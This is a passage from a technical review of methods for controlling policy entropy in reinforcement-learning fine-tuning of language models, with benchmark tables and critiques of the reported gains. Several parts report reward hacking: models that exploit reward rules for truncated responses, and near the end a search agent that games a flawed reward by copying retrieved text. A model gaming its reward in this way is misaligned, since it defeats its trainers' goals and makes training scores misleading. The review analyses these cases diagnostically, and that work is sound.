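Cui and colleagues designed their two methods to interfere with as few tokens as possible. Both use the covariance score introduced earlier, which for token $i$ in a batch of $N$ tokens is

$$C_i=\Big(\log p_i-\frac1N\sum_j\log p_j\Big)\Big(A_i-\frac1N\sum_j A_j\Big)$$

Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens with scores between 1 and 5 and drops their gradients. It selects 0.02% of all tokens in the batch, or 400 in a batch of two million. KL-Cov penalises the highest-scoring tokens when their probabilities move away from what they were when the model generated them. It applied this penalty to 0.2% of tokens in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% in a 32-billion-parameter one. Dropping the gradients of more tokens in Clip-Cov, or increasing the penalty's weight in KL-Cov, gives higher entropy.

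A token can score high under Clip-Cov because it is likely and belongs to a correct response, or because it is unlikely and belongs to a wrong one. But even a token with probability 1 has a log-probability above the batch average by only about the entropy. In groups of eight, the largest possible advantage is 2.65, so if entropy is below about 0.38 nats and advantages average zero, a likely token in a correct response can't reach a score of 1. Clip-Cov then drops only unlikely tokens in wrong responses, so it works by limiting what Hao and colleagues call suppression, although discussions of entropy collapse usually focus on overconfidence in correct answers.

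Cui and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5 models, with 8 updates per batch. They measured average accuracy over 32 attempts for the AIME and AMC contests, and used a single answer per problem for three other math benchmarks and one quantitative science benchmark. Their reported averages differ from the plain means of the seven scores, so the table gives both.

| Method | 7B, as printed | 7B, plain mean | 32B, as printed | 32B, plain mean |
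|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 39.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 41.7 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 41.1 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both beat GRPO and clip-higher by either calculation, but which of them did better on the 7B model depends on the calculation. Once GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. KL-Cov's entropy curve was also smoother than Clip-Cov's.

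The larger gains on the 32B model, such as KL-Cov's 15 points on AIME 2024, may partly reflect a weak GRPO run. GRPO scored 21.8% on that contest with the 32B model, barely more than the 21.2% it scored with the 7B model. *DAPO* reports 36% from the same 32B base model before it raised the upper clipping limit, though its setup differed in other ways. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open training library, provides the scripts, so other teams can check the result.

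### Controllers that aim at a target

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov raise entropy but don't aim for a particular value. EntroPIC does, by borrowing the proportional-integral controller from engineering, which corrects a quantity according to its present error and the sum of its past errors. In the version of Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, the control signal at step $t$ is

$$\alpha_t=K_p(\mathcal H_t-\mathcal H^*)+K_i\sum_{k<t}(\mathcal H_k-\mathcal H^*)$$

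where $\mathcal H^*$ is the target and $K_p$ and $K_i$ are constants. The software multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by $1+\alpha_t$ and the loss on tokens with negative advantages by $1-\alpha_t$. If entropy is too low, $\alpha_t$ is negative, so rewards count for less and penalties for more. The final version reweights only tokens with a probability above a threshold such as 0.95. Masking such tokens changed entropy more than masking unlikely ones, presumably because there are so many more of them.

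The sum of past errors matters because a purely proportional controller produces no signal when the error is zero. Suppose that a signal of −0.2 would just cancel the downward drift of entropy, and that $K_p$ is 2. Without the sum, entropy settles 0.1 nats below the target, because only an error of that size produces the signal. With the sum included, the sum keeps growing until the error is gone. Yang and colleagues prove that the sum is necessary when training on reused samples but not when training is strictly on-policy. The on-policy result is hard to reconcile with the covariance account, in which a well-calibrated model loses entropy even on fresh samples, so the sum is probably useful there too.

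Yang and colleagues report that they trained on more than a million prompts and that a 1.5-billion-parameter model outscored two others built on the same base model. That comparison is between whole training recipes, so it can't isolate the controller's effect. In an independent rerun on Qwen3-4B-Base, EntroPIC averaged 46.6% per attempt on three mathematics benchmarks, slightly below GRPO's 47.2%, but it solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts (75.3% compared with 74.0%).

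AEPO, introduced by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Arbitrary Entropy Policy Optimization Breaks The Exploration Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, controls entropy through the sampling temperature. They found that a plain entropy bonus tended to be either too weak to stop the decline or so strong that it dominated the optimisation. AEPO keeps the GRPO objective and adds a second policy-gradient term. For this term, the model generates extra responses at a high temperature if entropy is below the target and at a low temperature if it is above. The term reinforces only the correct responses.

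At a temperature of 1.5, tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 appear with probabilities of 0.586, 0.254 and 0.160. If all three lead to correct answers, the extra term pulls the model towards this flatter distribution. If only the most common token does, the term still makes the model more certain, but less so than at a lower temperature. This is why the theorem behind AEPO proves only a relative increase in entropy. Unlike an entropy bonus, the term never favours a wrong answer because it adds variety.

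The average score on seven benchmarks improved over GRPO by a similar amount for all three models tested, from 47.7% to 49.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 51.6% to 53.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 67.8% to 69.2% for Qwen3-4B. A plain entropy bonus gave no improvement on the two Qwen2.5 models. The extra term also gives the model more correct responses to learn from, so some of the gain may be unrelated to entropy. A run with the same term at an unchanged temperature would separate the two effects.

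Wang, Li and colleagues also report that performance first rises and then falls as the entropy target increases, which they take as evidence of an optimal range. Cui and colleagues saw no relation between the entropy they imposed and performance. These findings need not conflict, because the optimal range may be wide or differ between models. However, neither study provides an entropy target for a new model.

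### Changed advantages, adaptive clipping and rounding errors

Petrenko and colleagues propose two further controls, REPO and ADAPO, each with an adaptive controller that maintains a target entropy. REPO changes the advantages, which can raise entropy because, under the covariance account, entropy rises when likely tokens get lower advantages and unlikely tokens get higher ones. ADAPO instead adjusts the upper and lower clipping limits separately. In runs that reuse samples, these methods gave the best results in the study and closed the gap to on-policy training.

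The same study found that part of the entropy loss can come from rounding. Many training programs store the model's outputs in the 16-bit format bfloat16 before computing the importance ratio. For a token with a probability of 0.01, neighbouring values of the log-probability in this format are 0.031 apart. Rounding both log-probabilities can therefore change the ratio by up to 3%, a noticeable fraction of a clipping limit of 0.2. Petrenko and colleagues prove that these errors raise the ratio on average. A ratio that is too high reaches the upper limit too soon and the lower limit too late, and both effects reduce entropy.

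The proof shows the direction of this bias but not that it matters, because the average bias is tiny, less than 0.01% for the token in the example if the two rounding errors are independent. The measurements are more persuasive, since tokens reached the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often with 16-bit rounding than in full precision. With the numerical problems fixed and no other change, their models solved 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones in AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate simulated apps, which they describe as the best results to date. If entropy collapses, it is worth checking the precision of this calculation before adding a controller.

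Petrenko and colleagues also argue that the path of entropy matters more than its final value. They support this by showing that test accuracy correlates with the total entropy accumulated up to each checkpoint. That correlation is partly automatic, because total entropy can only grow during a run and accuracy usually grows too. Their comparison between whole runs is better evidence. Algorithms whose entropy collapsed early performed significantly worse, while runs that differed in entropy only over the last steps performed about the same.

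### Following a planned curve

If the path that entropy takes during training matters, planning it may help. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the clipping limits depend on a token's probability and on the stage of training. Widening the upper limit for unlikely tokens and narrowing it for likely ones raises entropy, while the same change to the lower limit reduces it. One of the paper's schedules raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second. Another lets entropy drop to 20% of its initial value, raises it to a ceiling that falls over time, and repeats the cycle.

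*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a blunter method, Entrocraft, which sets a range for entropy at each point in training and discards some responses when entropy leaves it. When entropy is below the range, Entrocraft trains only on responses with negative advantages, and when entropy is above it, only on those with positive advantages. Both Hao and colleagues and Jin and colleagues had found that training on only one of these kinds of response moves entropy strongly in one direction.

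Training with a constant entropy target of 0.5 nats became unstable after about 200,000 samples, which Li and colleagues attribute to a shortage of wrong responses. If 15 of the 16 responses in a group are right, only one can be used in an update to raise entropy. Although the method was designed to preserve entropy, it performed best with a schedule that lowered the target range linearly from 0.6–0.7 nats to 0.1–0.2.

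With GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, Entrocraft raised mean@32 over three mathematics benchmarks from 47.2% to 53.0%. (The paper reports 53.5%, but its three scores average 53.0%.) With GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of tokens, the gain was smaller, from 47.4% to 49.8%. Most of the difference between the two gains comes from the AMC contest, where Entrocraft gained almost eight points with GRPO and lost more than one with GSPO. This suggests that chance contributed to the larger gain.

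The longer runs are more informative about whether collapse causes the plateau:

| Method | MATH500 after 100,000 samples | after 400,000 | AIME 2025 after 100,000 | after 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2 | 76.6 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Clip-higher | 76.0 | 78.8 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 76.5 | 77.5 | 10.9 | 15.0 |
| Entrocraft | 76.9 | 79.9 | 13.1 | 16.2 |

GRPO made no progress on AIME 2025 after the first 100,000 samples, while three quite different methods of keeping entropy up each gained three to four points. This is good evidence that Cui and colleagues' accuracy ceiling is not a limit on what a model can learn. Clip-Cov also shows the risk of raising entropy without a target. Its entropy exploded after 300,000 samples, and by the end of training its MATH500 score had fallen from 79.7 to 77.5, although its AIME score still rose slightly.

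The controls compare as follows:

| Method | What it changes | Direction in which it moves entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus | objective | up |
| Adaptive bonus | weight of the bonus | up, only below the target |
| KL penalty | objective | towards the reference model's entropy |
| Clip-Cov | gradient of a few tokens | up |
| KL-Cov | penalty on a few tokens | up |
| EntroPIC | weights of rewarded and penalised tokens | both |
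| AEPO | extra samples at a higher or lower temperature | both |
| REPO | advantages | both, through a controller |
| ADAPO | clipping limits | both, through a controller |
| Chen, Shi and colleagues | clipping limits, by token probability | both |
| Entrocraft | which responses enter the update | both |

### How far to trust the reported gains

Most of these results come from Qwen models, whose mathematics scores can rise even with random rewards. In the clearest result for another family, Jin and colleagues' own entropy control hardly raised Llama's accuracy. Petrenko and colleagues average their training curves over several seeds, but the other comparisons give one score per method, usually without an error range.

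In nearly every case, the researchers who proposed a method also ran the competing methods. They know how to tune their own method and have less reason to tune the others, so third-party reruns are valuable. The closest thing to a third-party rerun is the comparison by Li and colleagues, who had an interest in Entrocraft but none in how the other methods ranked against each other. All the methods in the table started from Qwen3-4B-Base, and the scores are averages over MATH500, AMC 2023 and an AIME contest.

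| Method | mean@32 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 47.0 | 71.9 |
| Clip-higher | 47.4 | 75.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 48.2 | 71.7 |
| EntroPIC | 46.6 | 75.3 |
| Entrocraft | 53.0 | 78.2 |

Apart from Entrocraft, no method changed average accuracy by more than one point. Clip-higher and EntroPIC improved pass@32 but not mean@32, as removing clip-high did in Park and colleagues' experiments. Clip-Cov improved mean@32 but not pass@32. An AIME contest has 30 problems, so solving or missing one problem changes the pass@32 average by 1.1 points, and most of the differences in that column amount to only a few problems.

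The reported gains from entropy control are not limited to pass@k. The AEPO, KL-Cov and Entrocraft papers all report higher average accuracy. But these gains tend to be about two points in 7-billion-parameter models. Clip-Cov is the only method with a published gain of that size whose mean accuracy has been checked independently, and it kept about half of the gain. The case for entropy control looks better in long runs, where ordinary GRPO has stopped learning and there is more room for improvement.

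### What a controlled entropy trace no longer shows

In a run without entropy control, a fall in entropy to near zero is a warning that the model's responses are becoming alike. A controller corrects the fall before it shows on the plot, so entropy that stays at its target is mainly evidence that the controller works. For example, Jin and colleagues' reweighting rule held Llama's entropy at its target, but accuracy stayed well below what the model reached with one update per batch.

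A controller can also meet its entropy target in useless ways. As in the earlier example, a response with 50 four-way forks among 1,000 tokens has the same average entropy as one with no forks and a 1.3% chance of a slip at every token. If training removes the forks, a controller can restore the average by adding slips, so the logged entropy stays the same even though the model has lost its alternative methods.

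Controlling entropy does not protect against a badly designed reward either. He and colleagues tested a rule that ignored responses cut off at the length limit, so the model received no penalty for unfinished answers. Accuracy on finished responses kept rising, but more and more responses hit the limit and overall training accuracy fell, which the team described as a form of reward hacking. The runs with and without this rule all had the same entropy target of 0.2 nats, so checking that entropy was at its target could not have distinguished them, but the share of truncated responses did.

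Some of the lost information can be recovered from the controller's own settings. If EntroPIC's signal keeps falling, or an adaptive bonus keeps growing, the controller is having to correct more and more to hold the target, and entropy would probably be collapsing without it. In Entrocraft, the corresponding quantity is the share of responses it discards. But these signals are no easier to interpret than entropy was. The pressure towards lower entropy grows whenever rewards reinforce what is already common, whether that is a sound method or an exploit. It also disappears when every group has uniform rewards, so if a controller hardly needs to act, the run may be healthy or may have stopped learning. Anyone who trains with an entropy target should therefore also log the control signal, the share of groups in which every response is wrong, and pass@k on held-out problems.

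## Experiments on entropy explosion

Measures that prevent entropy collapse can raise entropy too much. Wu and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the *DAPO* recipe, which included an upper clipping limit of 0.28 but no entropy bonus.

In the run from the opening section, entropy spiked between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high, though elsewhere the paper dates the surge to around step 100. Accuracy rose during the spike and stalled after about step 100. High entropy may not have caused the stall, because accuracy also rose early and then levelled off in a run without clip-higher.

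An obvious remedy is to lower the upper limit a little. Wu and colleagues tried this and report the following AIME 2024 scores:

| Upper clipping limit | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 32.29 |
| 0.22 | 34.90 |
| 0.24 | 34.17 |
| 0.26 | 40.63 |
| 0.28 | 39.69 |

They call the effect marginal and conclude that adjusting the limit can't solve the problem. That is fair for the change from 0.28 to 0.26, which raised the score by less than a point and did not remove the plateau. But the full range of scores is more than eight points, nearly as large as the gain from their own method on the same contest.

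### Penalties and the group baseline

Wu and colleagues then separated the model's responses by the sign of their advantage. Entropy rose most steeply in the penalised responses, which also accounted for most of the entropy early in training, while it stayed fairly stable in the rewarded ones. This doesn't show which updates raised the entropy. Deng and colleagues found that wrong responses tend to have higher entropy anyway.

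There is a plausible mechanism, though, by which penalties raise entropy. A penalty moves probability from the sampled token to the alternatives, which raises entropy if the token was likely and lowers it if the token was unlikely, as in the earlier three-token example. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports both effects in training. Most sampled tokens are likely, so penalties usually raise entropy.

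The baseline determines which responses training penalises. Wu and colleagues argue that a few high rewards can raise the group mean so much that training penalises competent responses. This can't happen with rewards of 0 and 1, because a correct response never scores below the mean. But on a hard prompt with at least one success, training with the mean as the baseline still penalises the great majority of responses.

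### The quantile baseline

Their remedy, Quantile Advantage Estimation, replaces the group mean with a quantile. The baseline is the smallest reward such that at least a fraction $K$ of the group scored that much or less. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of $p$ in the group, this gives

$$b=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p\le 1-K\\ 1 & \text{if } p>1-K\end{cases}$$

With their default $K$ of 0.4, a prompt counts as hard if the model solves it at most 60% of the time. On hard prompts, right responses get a positive advantage and wrong ones get zero. On easy prompts, wrong responses get a negative advantage and right ones get zero. For groups of eight, the advantages are:

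| Right responses | Mean baseline: right / wrong | Quantile baseline: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +2.31 / 0 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +2.00 / 0 |
| 6 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 0 / −2.31 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 0 / −3.02 |

The model therefore learns only from successes on hard prompts and failures on easy ones. About 80% of responses in the team's runs had zero advantage.

Wu and colleagues also offer a guarantee about entropy. They treat a whole response as a single action with its own logit and assume a small step. With $p_a$ the probability of response $a$, $r_a$ its reward and $\eta$ the learning rate, they write

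$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_a,\ p_ar_a)+\eta\,b\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_a,\ p_a)$$

The second covariance is positive unless all responses are equally likely, so the change in entropy increases with the baseline. Among baselines between 0 and 1, a baseline of 0 therefore gives the smallest increase in entropy (or the largest fall), and a baseline of 1 gives the largest increase. The paper calls this "two-sided entropy safety", which overstates the result because it only compares baselines over one step. It sets no limit on entropy, which could still explode with a baseline of 0.

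The derivation has a more serious problem. It takes the logit change to be $\eta p_a(r_a-b)$, but this form is valid only if the advantages average zero over the model's responses. Otherwise, one has to include the opposite shift that each sampled response causes in the other logits. With $\bar r$ the model's average reward, the expected change is then

$$\eta\big[p_a(r_a-b)-p_a(\bar r-b)\big]=\eta\,p_a(r_a-\bar r)$$

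and the baseline cancels. Take three responses with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a reward for the first only, and a learning rate of 0.5. The paper's formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.109 nats with a baseline of 0 and by 0.024 with a baseline of 1. The expected first-order fall is 0.049 in both cases. Real training uses only a few samples per prompt, reuses them and clips, so the baseline can still affect entropy. The proof doesn't cover any of these effects, and the case for the method rests on its experiments.

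In one experiment, the team raised $K$ to 0.8, so prompts counted as easy once the success rate passed 20% and most training came from penalties. Entropy climbed, responses lengthened and accuracy levelled off early. With $K$ at 0.2, entropy stayed low and training was stable, but accuracy improved little. In another experiment, they started from the mean baseline and made one change at a time to how it treats responses. When the upper clipping limit was 0.28, dropping only the penalties on hard prompts worked almost as well as the full method. When the limit was 0.20, dropping only the rewards on easy prompts worked better. The result at 0.28 is much stronger evidence than the split by advantage sign that penalties cause the trouble under clip-higher, because the researchers removed the penalties and observed the effect.

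The accuracy results are good but uneven. The table gives averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, with 32 attempts per problem. The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B-Base and the last is for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

| Starting method | mean@32: mean baseline | mean@32: quantile | pass@16: mean baseline | pass@16: quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | 54.8 | 58.7 | 75.1 | 75.7 |
| Clip-Cov | 54.3 | 57.9 | 72.4 | 75.2 |
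| KL-Cov | 54.8 | 55.4 | 71.3 | 75.0 |
| GSPO | 55.0 | 56.5 | 71.3 | 72.3 |

Most of the gain over clip-higher comes from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 39.7 to 48.2, or about two and a half more problems out of 30. The paper gives no error ranges for these scores. With clip-higher, the quantile baseline hardly changed pass@16, so it mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

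### Three routes to high entropy

Entropy can rise too far because a bonus is too large or a clipping limit too loose, because penalties outweigh rewards, or because the software that generates the text computes different probabilities from the software that trains the model. These causes can combine. In Wu and colleagues' run, a loose upper clipping limit seems to have let penalties outweigh rewards.

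Researchers can directly test whether an oversized entropy bonus causes entropy explosion, because they set its weight themselves. Cui and colleagues saw entropy explode at a weight of 0.01 but not at 0.005. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that before training with a strong bonus, a few tokens in a response had high entropy and most had little, but afterwards nearly every token had high entropy. The paper suggests a chain reaction, in which one odd token makes the next harder to predict. Long responses would then be especially vulnerable. If each token had a 0.01% chance of starting a chain reaction, one would occur in about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token responses.

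The clearest test of penalties is to train on penalties alone. When Jin and colleagues did this with two models, entropy ended high in both. Weakening the rewards has a similar effect. *UloRL* (2025) excluded from the update any tokens in correct responses that the model already gave a probability above 0.99. Entropy rose during training in all three models tested, but fell when the update included every token.

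Giving penalties more weight than rewards isn't always harmful. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, validation performance was best when positive advantages had half the weight of negative ones. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training only on wrong responses slowed entropy collapse, especially in mathematics, but on logic tasks the flatter entropy curve was accompanied by lower final accuracy. The right balance probably depends on how often the model already succeeds.

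Penalties can also raise entropy less directly. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained agents to carry out household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), shop on a simulated website (WebShop) and answer questions using a search engine. Entropy first fell as the models learned the required format, then surged, subsided and surged again. The researchers attribute the surges to similarities between the agents' trajectories, the records of everything an agent writes in an attempt. If the model represents a right and a wrong trajectory in nearly the same way, penalising the wrong one also makes the right one less likely.

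For a group of $G$ trajectories, the average change in log-probability is proportional to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{G}A_jc_j$$

where $A_j$ is the advantage of trajectory $j$ and $c_j$ measures how far an update on it also moves the whole group. Suppose four trajectories have an advantage of +1 and a $c$ of 1, and four have an advantage of −1 and a $c$ of 1.5. The sum is −2, so the group becomes less likely on average even though half of it was right. Correctly formatted trajectories are by then the likely ones, and taking probability from them raises entropy, as the covariance account predicts.

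In Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop, penalised trajectories had larger values of $c$ just before a surge, and the pattern weakened and partly reversed afterwards. This timing supports the explanation. Li, Im and Li also added a loss that trains the model to represent right and wrong trajectories differently. Entropy became smoother, and the WebShop success rate of Llama-3.2-1B under GRPO rose from 0% to 79.7%. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B was only 3.1 points. The extra loss may help in other ways, so these results don't prove that similarity caused the surges.

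### Mismatch between sampling and training software

Most systems generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that both load the same parameters but give the same token slightly different probabilities, because they differ in low-level code, order of addition and numerical precision. Training that looks on-policy is therefore off-policy. The differences accumulate over a response. If they are independent and about 1% per token, the two programs' probabilities for a whole response will typically differ by about 10% after 100 tokens and by a factor of nearly three after 10,000.

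*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) attributes the mismatch to the number format. Bfloat16, the usual choice, covers a wide range of values but in coarse steps. The next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in FP16, another 16-bit format. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

The experiments used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually train the model to solve nearly all of them. In bfloat16, GRPO's accuracy peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another, then collapsed. A correction that dropped responses with too large a mismatch kept training stable and reached 95%, but learned slowly. With FP16, accuracy reached 99%. Training in bfloat16 was also stable when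 the sampling program used 32-bit numbers, although sampling took nearly three times as long. The runs that differed only in precision show convincingly that numerical error can break training.

Qi and colleagues don't show that the mismatch makes entropy explode, because they report reward, AIME scores and the size of the mismatch, but not policy entropy. The mismatch grew before every training collapse, and some tokens ended up with a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other.

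*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles text, images and sound, links the mismatch to entropy. It includes entropy logs and describes a feedback loop in which garbled sequences enter the training data, become more likely and drive entropy up explosively. The problem was worst for long responses. The training method discards a response if its entropy is far above the batch average, or if the two programs assign probabilities that are too different to any one of its tokens. Because the final objective uses both filters, its stable training doesn't show how much of the problem was due to mismatch.

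Numerical error doesn't always raise entropy. As described earlier, Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding the importance ratio lowers it. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) found that a correction for mismatch caused what it calls rapid entropy collapse, because the correction removed many low-entropy responses. The report uses that term for both sharp rises and sharp falls, so the term alone doesn't show whether entropy rose or fell.

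Later work also disputes that precision is the whole cause. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch without eliminating it, and that the mismatch also arises when the sampler runs on older parameters. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), the mismatch appeared at around step 300, just as validation accuracy collapsed. Smaller updates suppressed it, whereas random rounding error alone wouldn't depend on update size. Correcting the mismatch token by token was the only technique that prevented collapse in *Beyond Precision*, but it only delayed collapse in the bfloat16 runs of Qi and colleagues.

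### What the text looks like

In the worst cases, the text becomes meaningless. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* shows a model that wrote coherent solution steps before training with a strong entropy bonus and largely meaningless strings of tokens afterward.

Li, Im and Li measured milder damage in 1,024 trajectories from each of several checkpoints. During entropy surges, agents repeated more of their sentences within a response, made more formatting errors, and more often chose product attributes that did not appear on the web page. Some of these faults persisted after entropy fell again. Deng and colleagues also counted more defects of form or language, such as mixed languages, in their higher-entropy run.

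When Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, response length diverged as entropy surged, but both stayed bounded with the quantile baseline.

High entropy doesn't mean that the reasoning is varied. Wu and colleagues examined the words at the positions where the model was most uncertain. At step 20, these included many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "perhaps". By step 80, entropy was far higher, but the words were more uniform, mostly formulaic openers such as "so" and "let". Word counts are a crude measure of reasoning, since "let" can begin many different arguments, but they provide no evidence that the extra entropy was producing new approaches. Jin and colleagues found that higher entropy went with more varied wording, but they compared whole answers from finished models, so both results can be right.

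### High reward during an explosion

Reward can stay high while the text deteriorates because it usually depends only on the outcome. If an agent repeats itself and still buys the right product, it earns the reward, and training reinforces the repetition along with the useful steps. Li, Im and Li think this is why the damage outlasts the surge. Their rewards for the household and shopping tasks did little to discourage this deterioration, since success earned 10 points and a formatting error subtracted only 0.1. In the household tasks, entropy rose noticeably after reward had plateaued.

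Held-out scores can also hide the problem when validation uses a lower temperature than training. Li, Im and Li generated training text in these tasks at a temperature of 1.0 but validated at 0.4, which makes unlikely tokens much rarer. Suppose that at 1.0 each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, with only one wrong alternative. Fewer than 1% of 500-token responses would then contain no errors. At 0.4, the chance of error per token drops to about 0.001%, and more than 99% of responses would contain no errors. The validation score could therefore look good while almost every training response contained errors.

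An engineer who reads the training text at this stage finds strange, repetitive responses with high rewards. In an entropy explosion, the agent may still be earning those rewards by doing the task, with the repeated sentences contributing nothing. An exploit can look similar, but there the strange behaviour is what gets the response past the checker.

*Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) describes instability itself as a form of hacking. In its account, noise or adjustments to individual tokens create false signals in the training objective. Training on these signals widens the mismatch between the two programs, which distorts the objective further until training collapses irreversibly. This can happen even if the checker has no flaws, so auditing the checker would not find the cause.

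Reward sometimes collapses after an entropy surge. When Li, Im and Li trained Llama-3.2-1B on WebShop without their extra loss, entropy surged, and reward then fell to zero.

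## Reports from single training runs that broke

Accounts of individual runs show the order in which things went wrong, which averages over many runs hide, but most are based on one random seed and one person's explanation. Some of the most detailed accounts are in Verma (2026), *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a self-published book about training on a small budget.

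### Five versions of a search agent

Verma trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions using a tool that searches Wikipedia, with several rounds of searching per question. The five versions tried different ways of controlling entropy:

| Version | Entropy control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps |
| 2 | large entropy bonus | entropy exploded and the text became incoherent |
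| 3 | smaller entropy bonus | no stable entropy |
| 4 | clip-higher alone | entropy collapsed, but later |
| 5 | Clip-Cov and clip-higher | entropy swung, then drifted from 0.73 to 0.64 nats |

Verma says that in version 1, the model's answers to each question became alike, their rewards stopped differing, and learning stalled, without a visible crash in reward. We would expect this order from the theory. But an entropy of 0.070 nats isn't exceptionally low. Jin and colleagues' Qwen model learned a good deal even in runs that ended with lower entropy.

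Verma concludes from versions 2 and 3 that an entropy bonus has no stable setting. Testing two weights can't establish that, and both Cui and colleagues and He and colleagues kept entropy up with a weight of 0.005. Verma's own list of remedies for collapse includes a bonus of 0.001. The records of version 3 also conflict. The pressure towards collapse returned according to one table, but entropy exploded more slowly according to another, so it is unclear whether the bonus was too small or still too large.

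In version 4, entropy looked stable for a while before it collapsed, so an engineer who stopped early would have concluded that clip-higher worked. Clip-higher raised entropy in Jin and colleagues' runs and led to an entropy explosion in Wu and colleagues' runs, so its effect depends heavily on the rest of the setup.

Version 5 used Cui and colleagues' settings for Clip-Cov, with an upper clipping limit of 0.28 and no entropy bonus. Verma describes a damped oscillation, in which entropy overshot, dipped and then swung less each time. An early journal entry recorded an equilibrium at 0.73 nats, but Verma corrected this when entropy was still falling towards 0.64 at step 750. Even 0.64 is more than three times version 1's starting entropy, so if both versions started from similar entropy, version 5 raised it. The book's overview plot interpolates between logged values, so it can't be used to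 confirm the shape of the swings.

Clip-Cov may not be the only reason entropy stayed up in version 5, which also rewarded good search habits when the answer was at least partly right. When Verma kept this reward and turned Clip-Cov off, entropy still stayed up, although accuracy fluctuated. A run that rewarded only the answer collapsed before Verma stopped it at around step 600. The search reward may have helped because, even when every answer in a group is right, the responses can differ in how many searches they used, so their advantages aren't all zero.

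Version 5's accuracy peaked and then declined despite steady entropy. The peak is uncertain because each validation set had only about 36 questions. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points (two more correct answers) on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and by 8.4 points (three more) on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches.

The TriviaQA score of 66.7% at step 750 dropped to 55.6% in an evaluation with 500 questions, and to 44.0% in a later evaluation of the same size. The last two scores differ too much for the choice of questions alone to explain the gap. Verma suspects that the checkpoint, search tool or scoring differed, and trusts only the finding that version 5 was the best of the five.

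### Turn counts as an early warning

A chapter titled "Strategy Collapse Comes First" draws on four later runs, in which Verma normalised each part of the reward separately. The number of turns the agent took per question spiked about 15 steps before reward fell. Verma interprets this as the model losing its strategy, and recommends saving a checkpoint and intervening when the count exceeds 1.5 times its baseline.

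The claim is about strategy and reward, so it doesn't show that strategies change before entropy does. Elsewhere, Verma says that entropy and other warning signals change 30 to 100 steps before reward. If both estimates applied to the same run, entropy would change before strategy. The behaviour also became more erratic, whereas one would expect it to narrow in an entropy collapse.

The four runs only weakly support a general rule. One crashed or became unstable, one ran out of memory around step 213, and another had learned nothing by about step 250. An alarm tuned on failed runs may also go off in healthy ones, such as Version 5, which began to solve some questions that require several facts as it learned to make 2.5 searches per question.

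*search r1 does the model actually learn to search* (2026) retrained many similar agents and also shows that search counts can rise in normal training. Agents trained with PPO, an older, related algorithm that learns its baseline, gradually increased their searches to the limit of three, while those trained with GRPO levelled off at one or two. Most of the runs eventually collapsed, so collapse seems common in this kind of training.

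### A run that gamed its reward

In an earlier run of the search agent, Verma used a reward with five parts:

$$R=F+w_g g-w_c c-w_d d-w_m m$$

Here $F$ measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and $g$ measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer. The other terms penalize the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls, and each $w$ is a weight.

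The flaw is that the other four terms count even when the answer is wrong. If every answer in a group has zero overlap with the correct one, these terms alone determine which responses training reinforces. Halving all four weights wouldn't change how those responses rank. A model can therefore earn reward by searching once and copying something from the passage it finds, even if the copied text doesn't answer the question.

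Verma gives this timeline, in which exact match is the share of held-out answers that match the correct one exactly:

| Step | Training score | Exact match | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | about 26.8% | support from passages improving |
| 1000 | about 0.50 | about 19.9% | about 88% support, about one search per question |
| 1302 | collapsed | poor | responses grew and hit the length limit |
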